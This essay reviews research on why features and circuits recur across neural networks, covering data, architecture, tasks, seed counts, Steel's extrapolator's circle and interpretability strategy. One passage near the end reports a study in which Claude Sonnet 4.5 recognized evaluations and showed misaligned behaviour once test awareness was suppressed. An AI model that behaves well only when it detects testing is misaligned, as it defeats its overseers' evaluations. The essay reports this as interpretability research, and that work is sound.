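### Data and architecture

Language models tend to represent the twelve months as points on a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this circle to how often words occur near each other. In ordinary text, the frequency with which two months appear together depends mainly on the interval between them, so March relates to April much as September does to October. Simple word-embedding models learn the strongest patterns in a table of such relations. The entry for words i and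 j is approximately

log(P_ij / (P_i × P_j))

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities.

As a small example, suppose the table covers the four seasons, and the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Apart from the constant pattern, the strongest patterns in this table are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), each with a strength of 0.8. Using them as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle. The remaining pattern, which contrasts spring and autumn with summer and winter, has a strength of only 0.2.

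Karkada and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The shapes they calculated closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. The months still formed a circle in the word embeddings after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

A developer could therefore examine a collection of text and predict, before training a network on it, that the network will arrange the months in a circle. This prediction covers the feature but not the circuit that uses it. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, works out which month comes six months after August using circular representations of numbers, none of which has a period of 12.

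Picozzi (2026) varied data and architecture separately in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. Picozzi built eight pairs of artificial languages. The two languages in each pair had the same word frequencies and were equally predictable, but they differed in which words tended to follow which. Picozzi then trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on each language. Switching to the other language in a pair changed the geometry of a network's predictions by more than 99 percent of the expected amount, while switching architecture hardly changed it.

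This is partly true by definition, since networks that predict a language accurately must make similar predictions, whatever happens inside them. Picozzi also compared ten published models of several architectures, ranking pairs of texts by how much each model's next-token predictions differed between the two texts. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.88, but only 0.62 when the rankings were based on middle-layer activations. The training data seem to constrain what a good language model predicts more than how it computes the prediction.

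Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, give architecture a larger role, concluding that it accounts for much of the apparent convergence. They used CKA to compare language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 on average, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. But CKA is biased towards wide representations, a bias that Gröger and colleagues corrected for. With 800 inputs, even two unrelated representations, each with 3,000 dimensions of equal variance, would score about 0.79. Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, which lowers this figure. Still, untrained networks have no learned mechanisms to share, so their high score is mainly a reason to be cautious about the measure. On the measure that Mahner and colleagues used, untrained vision models scored near the bottom.

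Usama and Chang's comparison of layers is more informative. They divided each trained model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be right. Average CKA similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The bias in CKA affects both parts, so it can't easily explain such a large gap. The models seem more alike in how they encode a problem than in how they produce an answer.

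*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that architectural family predicted alignment between models better than training organisation or data source did. It doesn't treat this as decisive, because architecture tends to vary with data and tasks.

Architecture has a clearer effect on circuits. One-layer transformers never formed induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' experiments, and Mamba continues repeated sequences without attention heads. Text contains repetitions, so any network trained on it benefits from continuing them, but the architecture limits how it can do so. A developer could therefore expect some form of induction in a new architecture trained on ordinary text, but not necessarily one built from two attention heads.

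Some similarities in design come from the habits of AI researchers, who, Huh and colleagues note, often aim for systems that reason like humans. They also note that a design succeeds partly because it suits the available hardware. A new kind of chip could therefore end some recurrence by making a different architecture practical.

### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

According to Huh and colleagues, every task a network must perform rules out some ways of representing the world. If each task ruled out half of the remaining ways, ten tasks would leave about one in a thousand.

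Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested this on pairs of small models with the same architecture. When they increased the share of training data that two models had in common, CKA rose in nearly every setting. To vary the task alone, they trained two image classifiers on the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits and changed how much the labels overlapped. At the lowest overlap, one classifier learned shapes and the other digits, and at the highest, both learned the full combination of shape, digit and colour. The representations became more similar as the overlap increased.

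The number of categories in this experiment also rose, from 8 or 10 to 800, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing a task from that of having a harder one. By Huh and colleagues' argument, both should increase similarity. They accept that recurrence could weaken if developers turned from general models to specialised ones. A system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

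Their account also implies that models should be most alike on problems they can solve. Usama and Chang found the opposite overall, with an average CKA of 0.897 on problems that most models failed and 0.830 on those that most solved. Mathematics was the exception, at 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to resemble each other. This explanation fits the argument about tasks, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

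The evidence for capacity is weaker. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that performed well on more tasks were more alike. But capable models often differ from weak ones in their data and training as well as their size. Mahner and colleagues found no reliable link between size and universality, and Gröger and colleagues found that much of the global trend disappeared when they corrected for size. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because a representation also depends on the inputs. The alignment that Huh and colleagues measured between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or real difference.

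A bias towards simplicity has firm mathematical support only in simple networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a review by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), cites a proof that deep networks without nonlinear functions develop similar representations because of how stochastic gradient descent selects among solutions. It's unclear how far this applies to circuits in transformers. What counts as simple depends on the architecture and the training algorithm, so a new algorithm could favour a different solution even on the same data. GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit is also far more complicated than the two-head solution that Adhikari found in tiny transformers.

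#### Adding a constraint

If constraints make networks converge, adding a strong constraint should make them converge further. Adversarial training adds one by training an image classifier on pictures with small changes designed to fool it, so that it learns to resist them. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that classifiers trained this way are highly similar, regardless of their architecture or random initialization.

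Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the test with four measures of similarity and three datasets. On the largest dataset, ImageNet1k, more robust classifiers did have more similar representations. On the two smaller ones, only one of the four measures showed a significant relationship. The classifiers' predictions on ordinary images agreed less, on average, as robustness increased.

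The disagreement seems to come from the final layer, which turns the representation into a choice of category. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced that layer in the robust ImageNet1k classifiers and trained the new one separately, the classifiers agreed more. So the same pressure can make one part of a network recur while another part still varies.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers usually judge a training run by its score on test examples like those used in training. But models with similar scores can behave differently on other inputs, a problem that D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers did almost equally well on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on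 degraded ones, such as pixelated images.

McCoy, Min and Linzen found a more extreme case in language the same year, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test. But when they were tested on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

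Data and tasks can make a mechanism recur only if the training examples favour it over the alternatives. Sentences with subject and object swapped are presumably too rare in the training set to favour one rule, so the copies could learn different ones. A developer who wants to know whether a mechanism will recur should therefore check how often a network without it would make worse predictions on the training data. For induction, this happens very often in ordinary text.

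More recent work finds differences inside networks that perform equally well. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small networks trained on handwritten digits matched in accuracy but kept different representations depending on their training history. The differences lasted through 50,000 updates. The effect may be weaker in large networks, but developers train language models in stages, so the order of the stages could also affect which mechanisms form. In Xu's comparison of language models, two models were equally accurate but only one depended heavily on a particular type of head.

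### What a handful of seeds can establish

Suppose that a share q of all training runs lack a mechanism. The chance that n independent runs all have it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that would still produce such a clean result 5 percent of the time is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This upper bound is 45 percent for five seeds, the number Gurnee and colleagues compared at each size of GPT-2, and 28 percent for nine, the number Trott used at each size of Pythia. Reducing it to 5 percent would require 59 seeds.

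The true share is probably well below the bound. If we start by treating every value of q as equally likely, then after five successes in five runs, the chance that a sixth run has the mechanism is 6/7, or 86 percent. That may be good enough for a prediction that depends on one mechanism.

However, both calculations apply only to further runs of the same recipe. Five seeds of GPT-2 give five samples of the seed's effect but only one of an architecture, dataset and training method, so for a new recipe n = 1 and the upper bound is 95 percent. Even that bound assumes the new recipe is drawn at random from the same population, which developers of new architectures deliberately leave.

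Studying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Li, Vu and colleagues point out that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi models all learned from parts of Common Crawl, an enormous archive of web pages. Shared data make the models less like independent samples. Suppose researchers examine ten models, and the correlation between any two in whether they have the mechanism is 0.5. The ten then estimate its frequency only as precisely as

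10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent models would. A few networks that differ in the suspected cause, like those trained on Picozzi's artificial languages, can be worth more than dozens of extra seeds.

### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists who test a poison on animals have a similar problem. Before they apply the result to people, they need to know that the poison works the same way in both. But if they have to study the whole mechanism in people to find out, they no longer need the animals. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

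Steel answers that researchers can use what they already know about the mechanism to identify the stages where the two species are likely to differ, and compare only those. One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. In both animals, the liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that damages DNA, but mice neutralize the compound much more effectively. To judge whether people are more like rats or mice, toxicologists can concentrate on that stage. Steel adds that if earlier differences can affect the outcome only through a later stage, researchers need to compare only the later one.

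In a neural network, the circle arises when someone has to analyse a new model completely to confirm that it contains a known circuit. Steel's method would start from what has changed. Suppose a developer replaces attention with a running state, as in Mamba. An induction circuit would still be useful, but information probably moves between positions differently. Researchers would therefore test where the network combines each token with the one before it and where it retrieves the pair. These tests would catch a difference like Mamba's one-token delay, and researchers could spend less time on features for single tokens. If the architecture stayed the same but the data changed from text to robot sensor readings, they would start with the features instead.

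Checking only a late stage is riskier in networks than in toxicology, because self-repair and parallel routes can let an earlier difference reach the output without passing through the part researchers measured. Network researchers also have less experience of where to expect differences, because most detailed circuit studies concern transformers, whereas toxicologists can draw on the metabolism of many species.

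The method also requires a trained network to test. A developer could train a small version first and look for differences that come from the architecture. This would miss mechanisms that form only in large models, such as Chinchilla's circuit for multiple-choice questions. Still, a targeted check on a small model takes far less work than a full analysis of a large one, and researchers would already know from the older models what to check.

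### Whether explanations outlast the models they came from

Researchers disagree about how much to invest in explanations that might carry over to future AI. Simon and colleagues describe a split in mechanistic interpretability between an ambitious camp, which seeks a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions.

A researcher on the weight-sparse transformers project argued in 2025 that future AI will probably look very different from current models, so knowledge that applies only to current models may soon be useless. The researcher added that a method is more likely to keep working, or at least to show warning signs before it fails, when people better understand why it works. By contrast, people who fix software by changing settings until a fault disappears don't know when it will come back.

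One success in training offers some support for extrapolating from an understood cause. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and in networks set up in the standard way, the best value falls as the network gets wider. Theorists worked out how initial weights and updates must scale with width for learning to proceed in the same way, as Simon and colleagues describe. Under these rules, the best learning rate stays nearly constant, so developers can tune it on a small network and use it for a large one. This also resembles standardization, because developers impose the scaling rules on every network. But the rules govern a training setting, not a circuit, and the theory behind them, which concerns infinitely wide networks, doesn't fully explain why they work so well at practical sizes.

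Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in 2025 by Neel Nanda and colleagues, takes the opposing view. The team had once aimed for near-complete reverse engineering but was disappointed by its own progress and that of others. It cites the persistent errors of SAEs, the effect of self-repair on causal experiments and the cost of networks designed to be interpretable. It had also predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would outperform ordinary classifiers on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

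The team's main example of pragmatic work comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 percent of the time. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood only part of what the model was doing. The direction was useful for evaluating that model, but researchers would have to find and check it again in another model.

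Nanda and colleagues expect that, if dangerous AI arrives soon, it will look fairly similar to current language models, so they consider studying the newest models a robust strategy. They accept that a very different kind of AI would weaken their case, but think it would also weaken nearly all other experimental safety research, and that it is hard to tell which findings will transfer. They are also wary of toy models and GPT-2 small, whose quirks may not generalize. This is a concern for any catalogue of mechanisms, because many of the best-studied circuits come from such models.

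Another of their examples suggests that old mechanisms can survive a new kind of training. Reasoning models receive extra training to work through problems at length. Researchers found that one such model differed most from the base model it was trained from at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". Given that word, the base model could backtrack reasonably well. When the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack, the pair recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The extra training apparently changed when the model backtracks more than its ability to backtrack. But reasoning training starts from the base model's weights, so mechanisms are more likely to survive it than a switch to a new architecture trained from scratch, which inherits none.

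Critics of the ambitious approach reply that no person could keep in mind all the detail that a large network has learned from the world. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes the answer. The indirect-object circuit, for example, failed on sentences about kisses and necklaces for reasons its description didn't include. But extrapolation doesn't require certainty. Engineers also work with incomplete descriptions, as long as they know roughly how large the errors can be.

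In the discussion of Google DeepMind's post, one critic objected that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's discoveries around their eventual uses. The critic preferred research that, if it succeeds, lets people know in advance that a method will work. A defender of the pragmatic approach answered that current techniques, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, might prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can know beforehand that they will.

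That may be a good enough reason to use a safeguard, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to predict what an untrained model will contain. Research into mechanisms has made such predictions possible in a few cases, such as Olsson and colleagues' modified transformers, where the researchers knew both what the circuit needed and what they had changed.
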